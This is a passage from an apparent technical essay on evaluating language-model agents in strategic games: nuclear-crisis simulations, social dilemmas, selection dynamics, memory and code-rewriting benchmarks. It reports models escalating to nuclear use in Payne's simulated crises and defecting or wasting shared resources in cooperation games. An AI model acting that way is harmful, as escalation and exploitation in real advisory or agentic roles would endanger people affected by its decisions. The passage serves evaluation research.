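There are good reasons to suspect that Payne's design encouraged escalation. The player who chooses the higher rung gains territory, and the gain grows with the gap between the rungs. The rules also count a strategic threat as a much weaker action until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which gives players a reason to use one. The models saw the territory balance and past actions every turn, so they could have learned some of these incentives from experience.

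The scenario texts also encourage escalation. All seven describe severe consequences for losing or backing down, and the first-strike scenario includes the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". A nuclear strike in that scenario is therefore weak evidence of the model's general disposition.

Payne had already answered a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models to act as they did. He argues that some historical context is useful, that each model played both sides, and that different models behaved very differently in the same setting. He also writes in his summary that the models had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be.

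His strongest point is that the models behaved differently. If the scenario alone determined the outcome, GPT-5.2 and Claude should have behaved alike in the open-ended games, and they didn't. This shows that the model matters too, but the rules and the text may still have raised the level of escalation for all three. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently in open-ended and deadline games, which is evidence that the set-up has a large effect.

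GT-HarmBench supports the same answer with much more data. Given the same Prisoner's Dilemma stories, models' cooperation rates ranged from 2% to 98%. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time with a story and 0% without one. The effect of the model depends on the scenario, and vice versa, so the dispute probably can't be settled in favor of one side.

A proper experiment would vary the objective and the action menu separately. Players would have either an explicit objective or none, and either a menu of actions or free choice, which makes four conditions with the same scenario and models. Distinguishing a nuclear-use rate of 95% from one of 75% would take roughly 50 games in each condition, or about 200 for a single pair of models. Testing the territory rule as well would double that total. Payne's tournament had only 21 games, but language models can play the extra games much more cheaply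 than people could.

### From the tests to deployed agents

These rates don't measure the chance that a deployed system will cause a disaster. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Armed forces use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, so a person would normally decide whether to follow a model's recommendation to attack. Neither test measures how often that person would follow it.

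GT-HarmBench is closer to this kind of use in one respect, because the model gives advice on someone else's behalf. But the model must choose between two actions, and a refusal counts as a failure. A real adviser could ask for more information, suggest a third option or decline to recommend either, and sometimes that would be the safest response. The benchmark also leaves out memory, tools and repeated dealings with the same party, all of which a deployed agent may have.

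The results also go out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, and two of the models in GT-HarmBench became unavailable before the researchers could repeat their runs. A newer model may score better or worse than the one it replaces, so a company that deploys it can't rely on the old score.

These results still give evaluators a reason not to rely on good behaviour in one setting. GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained to someone who watched it only in Payne's open-ended games, and Claude Opus 4.5 would have seemed a reliable cooperator to someone who read only its answers to stories. Before deploying an agent, an evaluator should test it with the instructions, objective and available actions it will have in use, then change them one at a time. A deadline and an order to win are good conditions to vary first because both are common in ordinary work.

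## Letting successful policies spread between rounds

A ranking from one round may not hold in the next, because users drop agents that do badly and copy ones that do well, which changes the mix of opponents everyone faces. In the opening example, every user switched to the defector at once and they all ended up with 10 points. If users switch gradually, the same three policies can lead to a much better outcome.

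The standard model of gradual switching is replicator dynamics, in which policies that score above the population's average gain share and the rest lose it. In its discrete form, the shares change once a round:

xᵢ(next round) = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄.

Here xᵢ is the share of policy i, fᵢ is its expected score against the current population, and f̄ is the average score of all policies, weighted by their shares. If a policy scores 10% above the average, its share grows by 10%. Only the shares change, so the model doesn't cover agents that rewrite their own policies.

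### The three policies over twenty updates

With equal shares, the defector expects 24.67 points and the average is 22.56, so after one update the defector's share is 33.3% × 24.67/22.56 = 36.5%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Updates | Cooperator's share | Defector's share | Tit for tat's share | Defector's score | Tit for tat's score | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 24.67 | 23.00 | 22.56 |
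| 1 | 29.6% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 23.18 | 22.34 | 21.68 |
| 2 | 26.0% | 39.0% | 35.0% | 21.80 | 21.81 | 20.90 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 41.3% | 38.7% | 19.55 | 21.33 | 19.85 |
| 5 | 17.7% | 40.6% | 41.6% | 18.76 | 21.47 | 19.72 |
| 10 | 13.5% | 20.6% | 66.0% | 18.02 | 25.68 | 23.86 |
| 20 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 85.8% | 18.97 | 29.92 | 29.87 |

Tit for tat's score overtakes the defector's after two updates. The defector's share keeps growing for two more updates because its score is still above the average, which the cooperator's low score pulls down. The defector's share peaks at 41.3% and then falls towards zero.

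The defector loses because its success makes the cooperators it depends on rarer. At the start, two-thirds of its score comes from cooperators (16.67 of 24.67 points). After five updates, cooperators supply only 8.9 points, and more of the defector's matches are against other defectors, where it scores 10. Tit for tat scores 30 against its own copies, so it does better as it becomes more common.

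The average payoff takes ten updates to get back above its starting level. An evaluator who reported only the final state would miss this dip. If defection could cause a catastrophe, the population might not survive long enough to recover.

The good outcome also depends on the starting population. Starting from 90% cooperators, 9% defectors and 1% tit for tat, the same formula leads to the worst result, a population of defectors scoring 10 each. The defectors multiply so fast by exploiting the cooperators that tit for tat falls to about 0.4% by the time the cooperators are nearly gone. Tit for tat can withstand at most sixteen defectors for each of its own members, and by then the ratio is far higher.

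An evaluator can check whether the outcome depends on the starting mix of policies by plotting the direction of change from every mix. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) includes such a plot for three types of agent built on the language model Kimi-K2. In one of its games, one type's share grew from nearly every starting mix, so the starting shares hardly mattered.

Defection could return even after the good outcome. After twenty updates, 14% of the population still cooperates unconditionally, because cooperators do as well as tit for tat once the defectors are gone. If chance pushed the cooperators' share above 44%, a new defector would outscore both policies and could spread. The formula includes neither chance nor newcomers, so many simulations use a finite population and add mutation, which gives a few users a different policy at random.

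Payoff size can also affect selection in a finite population. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not affect the formula above, because the factor cancels. But Han and colleagues point out that larger stakes strengthen selection when the population is finite, and in their simulations this helped unconditional defectors invade. An evaluator who simulates selection should therefore report the payoff scale and the update rule with the result.

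### Selection with and without a way to sustain cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues applied selection to language models in CoopEval, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning.

The models played four social dilemmas. The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the Public Goods Game, three players chose whether to contribute to a pot that grew by half and was then split evenly. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5, and the lower price won a bonus at the other seller's expense. If both named 5, they got 5 each, but a seller who named 4 against 5 earned 6, so each had a reason to undercut the other. In the Trust Game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided whether to share the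 returns.

As described earlier, the newer models defected nearly every time in the one-shot versions. The researchers then added four mechanisms that could make cooperation pay:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each turn, and they see everyone's moves from the last three turns.
- Reputation: partners change every turn, but each player sees the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
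- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they all know in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if all the players accepted it.

A good design can remove the dilemma. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could transfer 2 points from a lone defector to the cooperator, leaving the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player would then earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other did. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. Delegating would then never be worse than defecting.

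Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain cooperation between self-interested players if repeated interactions are likely enough to continue. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because everyone defecting is also an equilibrium.

The researchers ran every possible line-up of models three times under each mechanism except reputation, where the partners had to vary. This produced more than 50,000 decisions. They then started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares 1,000 times using the table of average payoffs. Each update multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × score), rather than by the score itself, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The models played no new matches during these updates, so the results show what happens when users switch models, not how the models themselves would adapt.

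On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average welfare with equal shares | Average welfare after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not possible to calculate |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not possible to calculate |

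Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was by driving out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. Selection increased cooperation when games were repeated. The largest gains were in the Public Goods Game (0.33 to 0.99) and the Traveler's Dilemma (0.36 to 1.00). The Prisoner's Dilemma started higher, so it had less room to improve, and rose from 0.77 to 0.98.

This is the same reversal as in the three-policy run. Exploiting others works while there are enough players to exploit, but models that cooperate with each other do better as they become more common. Selection therefore strengthens whatever behavior the rules reward. To predict whether competition will make agents more or less cooperative, a developer needs to know whether other players can remove the advantage of defecting.

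Selection can also change the ranking. In one example, the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-best score of the six models and ended with the second-worst. Averaged over the three repeats, it fell less, from first to third. Qwen may have profited at first from Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice under contracts. That problem usually eased once Qwen and GPT-4o, which occasionally defected, had lost share.

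The selection test couldn't be run for reputation because reputation matches don't produce a payoff for one model against another. Partners change every turn, and how a player treats its current partner depends on what that partner did with others, so a player's score depends on the whole group. Testing selection would require new matches each time the models' shares of the population changed. This is an important gap because agents that serve many users will often meet strangers.

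The reputation results before selection are somewhat concerning. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated on the last turn than with partners who had no history. Giving models the fuller record made cooperation slightly worse, although in theory it should help them tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection.

The near-perfect scores came after a thousand updates, which is a lot of selection, and every run started from equal shares of the same six models. None of the entrants was built to exploit the others. The scores show that cooperation can win within this field, but a new entrant could still disrupt it.

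### When matches are likely to end soon

Repetition can support cooperation only if the players expect to meet again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied that expectation directly in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Payne also ran the nuclear-crisis tournament described in the previous section.

Seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, produced almost 32,000 decisions from language models. Six of the tournaments started with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The strategies included tit for tat, grim trigger and a Bayesian program that estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using. The models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each move.

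Each tournament had five rounds, with selection between them. A strategy's number of copies changed according to

N(next) = N × (F / F̄)²,

where F is its average score per move and F̄ is the average of the strategies' scores, counting each strategy once. Squaring the ratio strengthens selection. The program then rounded the numbers and adjusted the total back to its original size.

| Tournament | Language models | Main changes by the last round |
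|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Win-stay, lose-shift rose to 6 copies and grim trigger to 5. Both models stayed at 2. |
| 25% | The same | Almost none |
| 10% | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The Bayesian program rose to 7 and GPT-4o mini to 3. Gemini stayed at 2. |
| 25% | The same | None |
| 75% | The same | Gemini rose to 16 and suspicious tit for tat to 8. Everything else died out. |
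| 10% with mutation | The same | The Bayesian program and generous tit for tat rose to 4 each, and Gemini to 3. |
| 10%, mostly language models | The same, plus Claude 3 Haiku | From 4 copies each, Gemini and the Bayesian program rose to 6, Claude rose to 5 and GPT-4o mini fell to 3. |

(Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and otherwise switches. Suspicious tit for tat starts by defecting and then copies its opponent.)

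The result was clearest in the 75% tournament, where matches lasted only 1.3 turns on average. The chance of another turn was 25%, and even grim trigger needs 50% to sustain cooperation at these payoffs. Gemini cooperated on only 2.2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated on 95.7% and died out after two rounds. Suspicious tit for tat survived because it is almost the same as always defecting in such short matches.

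Gemini won that tournament, but the survivors nearly always defected, so they would have scored about 1 point a turn, a third of the score for mutual cooperation.

The overall averages, 2.207 points a move for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o mini, don't show most of this. GPT-4o mini was present only while there were still cooperators to play with, whereas Gemini's average probably includes the later rounds of mutual defection. When entrants survive for different lengths of time, evaluators should compare their scores round by round.

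The rounding rule is a simpler explanation for the lack of change in the population at 25% than the "Equilibrium Sweet Spot" that Payne and Alloui-Cros propose. Leaving aside the final adjustment of the total, a strategy with two copies has to score about 12% above the mean to gain a third, or 13% below it to lose one. A strategy that scored 10% above the mean in every round would therefore stay at two copies, although without rounding it would roughly double over four updates. The unchanged population shows only that the differences in score were fairly small, which doesn't establish that the strategies were in balance.

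Rounding makes the other small changes hard to interpret too. The researchers ran each of the four core tournaments only once, so a difference of one copy can easily be luck. Their text gives Gemini four copies at the end of the mutation tournament, but the population table lists three. The collapse at 75% is much too large for these problems to explain, but the ranking of the models at 10% is weak evidence.

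### Larger groups end up selfish

So far, each match has had only two or three players. Willis and colleagues simulated selection with groups of 4 and 64, and cooperation did much worse in the larger groups.

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, instead of choosing every move itself. The prompt asked for either a Collective strategy, which puts the group first, or a Selfish one. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. This gave them 9,216 programs, which they could run in large groups without further calls to the models.

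Two of the games were the threshold game and the shared stock from the section on joint harm. The third was a public goods game, which doubled the group's contributions and split the total equally among everyone. Each game lasted 20 turns. Players could see how many others had cooperated but not who they were.

The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, the program did the following:

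1. It put users into random groups until each had played at least four games.
2. It paired each user with another at random. The user copied the other's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other's score minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection.
3. With a probability of 0.25% each, it replaced the user's model or attitude with a random one.
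4. It gave every user who had changed a new program from the matching set.

The researchers set β to 1, which makes selection fairly weak. A user copies an equally successful user half the time and one who is ahead by the largest possible margin 73% of the time. For each game and group size, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each and averaged the results from the last 100 generations.

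| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here is scaled from the lowest total the group could reach to the highest. In groups of 64, Selfish users dominated all three games and welfare was low. But the attitude label doesn't reliably predict behaviour. In the shared-stock game, small groups reached 91% of the possible welfare even though 44% of users were Selfish, mainly because Gemini's Selfish strategies do well together in small groups.

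Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance groupings. Some small groups consist entirely of Collective users, whose high scores encourage others to copy them. If half of all users are Collective, this is true of one in 16 groups of four but almost no groups of 64. However, one of the paper's own checks counts against this explanation. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four should average out lucky groupings and lower the Collective share, but the share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% with the shared stock.

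Incentives may matter more. In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 gives every player 2/n, where n is the group size. The contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.50 to 0.97. Larger groups also weaken retaliation. A player who stops contributing in response to a defector lowers that defector's payoff by 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, and lowers each cooperator's payoff by the same amount.

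The main result, that the larger groups carried a greater risk of low welfare, also held when the strength of selection (β) was set to 0.25 or 4. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective users. The researchers didn't vary the mutation rate.

### Strategies handed down in words

Users can copy strategies as well as a choice of model. In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let new agents read the strategies of successful ones (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*).

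Twelve agents, all using the same model, started with 10 units each. On each of 12 turns, they met in pairs, and one agent chose how much to give to the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so they couldn't repay a partner directly, but donors saw information about how the recipient had behaved towards others. After the last turn, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them in the next generation. This continued for ten generations.

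Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude's strategies came to include increasingly elaborate ways of punishing agents that gave too little, while GPT-4o's became more distrustful. When agents could pay to punish others, Claude's groups earned still more, but the other two models' groups didn't benefit. All three models are now old, so this ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

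The experiment also shows why it matters which agents punish free riders. An agent that gives to everyone avoids the effort of withholding donations from free riders but benefits when others withhold them, which researchers call second-order free riding. The cooperators left at the end of the three-policy run are in this position, and if they become too common, defectors can return.

It is harder to tell whether selection caused the changes in these groups, because new agents wrote new strategies instead of copying old ones. A model may tend to make strategies more or less generous whenever it rewrites them, and Vallinder and Hughes did not run a comparison in which agents survived at random.

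A later experiment, described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), included that control. It used populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and their prompts were rewritten versions of a successful agent's prompt. The market was not a social dilemma, but it involves the same problem of separating selection from rewriting.

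When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the program removed agents at random instead, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The second rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half the size of the first. Without the random-removal control, a reader would probably have credited selection with the whole improvement.

Selection also changed behaviour that the market didn't reward. In another version, Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for each unit of text they produced and didn't score them on whether their answers were right. Agents wrote less, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Selection could similarly increase harm to outsiders if that harm goes along with a higher score, so an evaluator should measure it again after selection.

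### Why the studies disagree

The four studies of social dilemmas reach different conclusions about whether cooperation survives selection, but they also differ in many other ways.

| Study | Players in a match | What players know about each other | What spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, with repetition | 2 or 3 | Everyone's moves on the last three turns | Models | Almost full cooperation |
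| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 2 | Up to 20 past moves in the match | Models and classic strategies | Reciprocators survived at 10% and 25%, but defectors took over at 75% |
| Willis and colleagues | 4 or 64 | How many cooperated, but not who | Models and attitudes | Mixed in small groups, poor in large ones |
| Vallinder and Hughes | 2, with a new partner each turn | Information about the partner's past behaviour | Written strategies | Depended on the model |

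Group size has the best experimental support, because Willis and colleagues changed it while keeping the models and the selection rule the same. But their test doesn't separate the number of players from the smaller return on each contribution or the weaker effect of retaliation.

The ability to single out defectors could explain much of the remaining difference. A player in a two-player match knows who defected and can retaliate without affecting anyone else, whereas retaliation in an anonymous group affects everyone. None of these studies varied this factor alone. It also can't be sufficient, because models under the reputation mechanism could see exactly who had defected and still cooperated much less than under repetition.

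Evidence on the starting mix is mostly indirect. The three-policy run shows that the mix can decide the outcome, and Vallinder and Hughes found that groups using the same model developed differently depending on their initial strategies, though they didn't set the starting mix deliberately. Tewolde and colleagues started only from equal shares, so their good result could depend on having enough reciprocators at the beginning.

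Mutation has had very little testing. In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a randomly playing agent back into the field each round, and reciprocal strategies still did well. Both language models became more forgiving. Gemini cooperated 11.0% of the time after being exploited, up from 3.4% without mutation, and GPT-4o mini did so 23.4% of the time, up from 15.5%. But a random player is a weak threat. A harder test would use a mutation that produces a capable exploiter, or a higher mutation rate in large groups.

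Cooperation can fail when matches are expected to be short, as it did when the chance of another turn was 25%. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that changing this chance made little difference, but they tried only 70%, 80% and 90%, which are all high enough to sustain cooperation in theory. The two results don't show where between 25% and 70% cooperation starts to fail.

Separating the explanations would take a more controlled version of the large-group study. In the public goods game, an evaluator could multiply contributions by 32 instead of 2 in groups of 64, so that each player would get back 0.50 for each unit contributed, as in groups of four. If cooperation recovered, weaker incentives would be the likely cause of the earlier decline. If it didn't, the evaluator could let players see who had defected and penalise those players individually, then repeat both versions with different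 starting mixes of strategies and different mutation rates. The programs already exist, so the extra runs would need few or no new calls to the language models unless the strategies had to use the new information.

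## Letting agents learn and revise between rounds

Selection changes how common each policy is but leaves the policies themselves alone. Many AI agents also change their own behaviour after seeing results, and they can do this in three ways:

- **Memory:** the agent's prompt includes a record of earlier turns or matches. The model stays the same, and deleting the record undoes the change.
- **Rewriting:** the agent edits the program, instructions or notes that it will use in the next round. An evaluator can read the edits.
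- **Retraining:** a training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An evaluator can save the old weights but can't easily read what changed.

In all three cases, each agent is adapting to opponents that are also changing. If A studies its loss to B and prepares a counter while B does the same, A's new policy is designed for a version of B that no longer exists. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that standard reinforcement learning assumes an unchanging environment, so it often fails when the other agents are also learning.

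The final score table has a similar problem. After ten rounds, it shows how the tenth version of each agent did against the tenth versions of the others, and one more round of learning can make it out of date. Averaging over all ten rounds doesn't help much, because the average mixes ten different policies. An evaluator therefore has to choose between rating the latest version and rating the agent's ability to keep learning. Rating the latest version makes sense if the owner will deploy it unchanged.

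### Why regret misleads

Regret is a common measure of learning. It compares a player's score with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made:

regret = (best total from repeating one action against the recorded moves) − (actual total).

Suppose a player cooperates with tit for tat for ten turns and earns 30. Tit for tat also cooperates every turn, and defecting against those ten recorded moves would earn 50, so the regret is 20. But a player who actually defected every turn would have earned only 14, because tit for tat would have retaliated.

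| Play against tit for tat | Actual score | Best score against the recorded moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Always defect | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Regret ranks the two players in the wrong order. It works when the opponent's moves don't depend on the player's, but in a repeated dilemma the opponent's reaction is the main reason to cooperate.

Policy regret fixes this by replaying the match and letting the opponent respond. Of the two options in the table, always cooperating then has a regret of 0 and always defecting has a regret of 16. If the opponent also learns between rounds, the replay has to continue into later rounds, because a defection now may change the policy the opponent uses next. This requires the evaluator to have saved copies of the agents.

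### Playing every saved version

Saved copies also make it possible to measure progress when everyone is changing:

1. After each round, save everything that determines each agent's behaviour, including its code, prompt, memory, settings and model version.
2. Switch learning off and play every copy against every other, including copies from different rounds.
3. Play every copy against a hidden panel of opponents that no agent has met.
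4. Plot the average payoff and the joint harm for the copies from each round.

The made-up win rates below show what this can reveal. A1 is agent A's copy from round 1, B2 is agent B's copy from round 2, and so on.

| Pattern | Copy | Against B1 | Against B2 | Against B3 | Average | Hidden panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | A1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| | A2 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
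| | A3 | 85% | 70% | 50% | 68% | 70% |
| Cycling | A1 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| | A2 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| | A3 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Overfitting to B | A1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| | A2 | 70% | 65% | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| | A3 | 85% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 35% |

An ordinary tournament would include only the matches between copies from the same round. A would win 50% in every round in the first two patterns, and 50%, 65% and 75% in the third. These win rates would show no sign of real improvement and would make overfitting look like the best result.

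The full table separates A's progress from B's. In the first pattern, A1 wins 50% against B1 but only 30% against B2, so B's improvement between rounds 1 and 2 lowers A's win rate by 20 points. A2 wins 50% against B2, so A's improvement recovers those 20 points. With cycling, the averages are flat, but the individual results show that each copy beats the rival's previous version and loses to its next one. A could beat B3 by going back to A1.

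Win rates aren't enough in a mixed-motive game. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat in round 1 and both switch to always defecting in round 2. Over ten turns, A's round-2 version (A2) beats B's round-1 version (B1) by 14 to 9, but A1 scored 30 against B1. Joint welfare in same-round matches falls from 60 to 20. The evaluator should also add up the harm over all rounds, because a disaster in round 3 still counts even if the agents have learned to avoid it by round 10.

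The number of pairings grows quickly as versions are added. Eight agents with 15 versions each make 120 copies and 7,140 pairings, which is manageable for small programs but expensive when language models choose every move. Using only the versions from rounds 1, 5, 10 and 15 reduces the total to 496 pairings.

The table can't show why an agent improved, so the evaluator should repeat the tournament from the same starting copies with some of the learning switched off. If no agent learns, any change in the scores is due to chance. If only one agent learns, the result shows how well it adapts to others that don't change. Letting agents revise their policies without seeing any results is also useful, since a second attempt may be better simply because the agent had more time.

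The order of opponents can matter as much as the learning method. For example, grim trigger cooperates until an opponent defects, then always defects. If it keeps defecting in later ten-turn matches, even against new opponents, it scores 30 + 9 = 39 when it meets tit for tat and then the defector, but only 9 + 14 = 23 when it meets the defector first. An evaluator should run several orders in which each opponent appears equally often in each position, and report how much the results vary. Each complete run of learning counts as one observation, however many matches the evaluator plays with copies of the resulting agent.

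### Agents that remember

Language models can adapt during a match because their prompt usually contains the moves so far. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests how well five models do this in a game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool on each of ten turns. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 a turn.

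In one part of the study, each model played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the model can't reach the target alone, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without help. In both cases, the model does best by contributing nothing. It can't know this at the start, so the fairest test is how much it contributes once the history shows that the outcome is settled.

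| Model | Units wasted after settlement, partners never contribute | Units wasted after settlement, partners always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three of the models adapted to their partners in this simple way, but none adapted properly to the risk. When the partners contribute their fair share, a player maximises its payoff by contributing nothing if p is below 1/2 and 20 units if p is above 1/2. No model's total changed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, so caution may not fully explain their contributions at low risk. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in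 none when it was 0.1.

When asked separately, three models mostly identified which plan paid more at each risk level, but their contributions hardly changed.

These failures caused joint losses that the success rate would not show. Groups of Gemini and groups of Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's groups lost 21% of the attainable payoff and Grok's lost 80%, mostly because Grok kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen contributed too little. When a mixed group needed one more fair share from each player in the last turn, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The prompts contained only the current game's history, so Gemini couldn't learn from one game that Qwen would stop contributing in the next.

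A longer memory might not have helped. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history seven models could see, from no turns to 80, in four social dilemmas with a 99% chance of another turn. It concludes that expanded recall erodes the models' cooperative intent. Each setting had only three repeats, and all the players in a match used the same model, so the result may not apply to mixed groups. The finding is still a good reason to report an agent's memory length with its score. Tewolde and colleagues also found that the cooperation that repetition produces deteriorates drastically when co-players vary, so a memory that helps with one partner may help little with the next.

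### Agents that rewrite their code

Two benchmarks have tested rewriting on a large scale. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had language models edit programs that compete in games such as poker and simulated tank combat. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used four competitive games and two tasks that involve making code run faster. Both focus on winning or efficiency. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the source of the previous section's plot of starting mixes, also let agents rewrite their programs, but in mixed-motive games.

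| | CodeClash | CATArena | Open-source games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 15 | 4, or 7 in a longer test | 10 |
| What agents see after a round | Results and logs of their matches | All logs, the leaderboard and everyone's code | The rival's last program and the history of play |
| What they may change | Their whole codebase, in up to 30 editing steps | Their program | Their program |
| Memory between rounds | Only what they write into their files | The previous round's feedback | The previous rounds' history |

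CodeClash ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each between eight models from 2025, a total of 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating, 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Over the course of a tournament, Claude's win rate rose and GPT-5's fell. GPT-5's programs may not have gotten worse, because in one-on-one play a model's win rate also falls when its opponents improve.

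Yang and colleagues argue that models adapt poorly because they rarely recover from a loss. Claude won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Losses are concentrated in difficult match-ups, so this drop is weaker evidence of poor adaptation than it looks. An unchanging program that won 95% of rounds in 70% of its match-ups and 15% in the rest would also win 71% overall, but only 25% of rounds after a loss.

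The models' editing records are more convincing. GPT-5, acting as a judge, judged that in almost 80% of rounds, neither analysis of earlier rounds nor testing could explain o3's edits. Claude tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tested theirs in about 20%. The researchers checked GPT-5's labels against human labels on 100 records.

Access to the rival's code did not consistently help models win. In an extra test with three models, GPT-5 won 7.8 percentage points more rounds when the players could see each other's previous code, although it looked at that code in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude looked in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly less often than without access.

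Yang and colleagues also tested models on two fixed ladders of programs written by people, which a model climbed by beating one opponent at a time. No model reached the top of either. Yang and colleagues call GPT-5 mini's results the best, at rank 57 of 58 and rank 260 of 264. But the scores match the main leaderboard much better if rank 1 is the strongest program, which would make those two results the worst. Models kept their code as they climbed, so the results depend partly on the order of opponents. The results are also limited evidence about models released since.

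CATArena is closer to the saved-copies procedure, because it plays each version against every version from every round. Fu and colleagues average these results for each round and fit a straight line to the averages, using its slope as the agent's rate of improvement. The table gives each agent's starting score and its slope per round. An average starting score is about 0.5, or 0.17 in Hold'em, where six programs play at once.

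| Model | Chess | Bridge | Hold'em | Gomoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.90, −0.061 | 0.79, +0.062 | 0.58, +0.072 | 0.88, +0.030 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.00, 0.000 | 0.00, 0.000 | 0.01, +0.006 | 0.23, +0.014 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.58, −0.214 | 0.20, +0.013 | 0.04, −0.011 | 0.33, −0.046 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58, −0.158 | 0.90, −0.083 | 0.01, +0.024 | 0.25, +0.156 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38, −0.044 | 0.47, −0.095 | 0.16, +0.025 | 0.48, +0.012 |
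| Qwen3-Coder | 0.58, −0.187 | 0.65, +0.003 | 0.20, +0.019 | 0.85, −0.196 |

The chess results show why older versions are worth keeping. No agent improved, and the average slope was −0.11 a round, so later programs were generally weaker than earlier ones. A table of same-round matches couldn't have shown this, because its average is always 0.5, however strong the programs are.

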